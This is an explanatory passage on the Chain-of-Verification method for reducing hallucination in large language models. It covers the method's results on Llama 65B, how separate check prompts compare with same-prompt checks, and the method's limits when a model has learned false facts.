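In one published example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked as a check where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, then leaves her out of the final list.

"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" tests Llama 65B, a base model, so every step uses exemplars. On questions such as which politicians were born in Boston, only about 17% of the names in the model's ordinary answers were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Recalling where a named person was born is easier than listing people born in a given city, and the method uses the easier task to check answers to the harder one.

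The most relevant test used 418 closed-book questions with several short answers each, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. Results also improved on lists and biographies. The baseline is few-shot direct prompting with the same examples. "Same prompt" means the model could see its draft while answering its checking questions, and "separate prompts" means it answered each question alone.

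| Test and measure | Plain exemplars | Checks in the same prompt | Checks in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several answers, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Lists from Wikidata, share of names right | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, share right | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Biographies, factual accuracy score | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

Separate prompts did better every time, which fits the snowballing results. A model with its draft in context tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Adding a step that compared each check with the draft raised the biography score to 71.4.

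The lists became more accurate partly because they became shorter. On the Wikidata questions, the best version answered all the checks together in a prompt that left out the draft. It reduced the wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but also reduced the right names from 0.59 to 0.38. On the questions with several answers, the method found more right answers and dropped wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not compare it with a vote that used the same amount of computation, so it is unknown which makes better use of the extra prompts.

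They also found that open questions ("Where was Clinton born?") worked better as checks than yes/no questions ("Was Clinton born in New York?"), because the model tended to agree with what a yes/no question suggested. On the Wikipedia category lists, the share of listed names that were correct was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions.

The same approach could check the trace from a reasoning exemplar. For the Corliss Archer question, the tester would start a new prompt without the trace, ask who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, and discard the trace if the answer differed from the name it gave. None of these studies tested this on chains of thought, and how well it works should depend on why the model states false facts.

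Suppose 60% of traces name the right actress, and the model confirms a right name 70% of the time when asked the separate question. If its false names are slips, it might repeat them only 10% of the time. Then 42% of all traces pass with the right name and 4% pass with a wrong one, so 91% of the traces that pass are right. If the model has instead learned the false names and repeats them 50% of the time, 20% of all traces pass with a wrong name, and only 68% of the traces that pass are right.

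This is the main limit of any check that relies on parametric knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that chain-of-verification may confirm wrong answers, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering. In the biography test, a commercial system with web search outperformed chain-of-verification on very rare facts but did worse on more common ones. A tester can tell random errors from learned ones by asking each checking question several times. If the same wrong name appears in nearly every reply, only an outside source will correct it.
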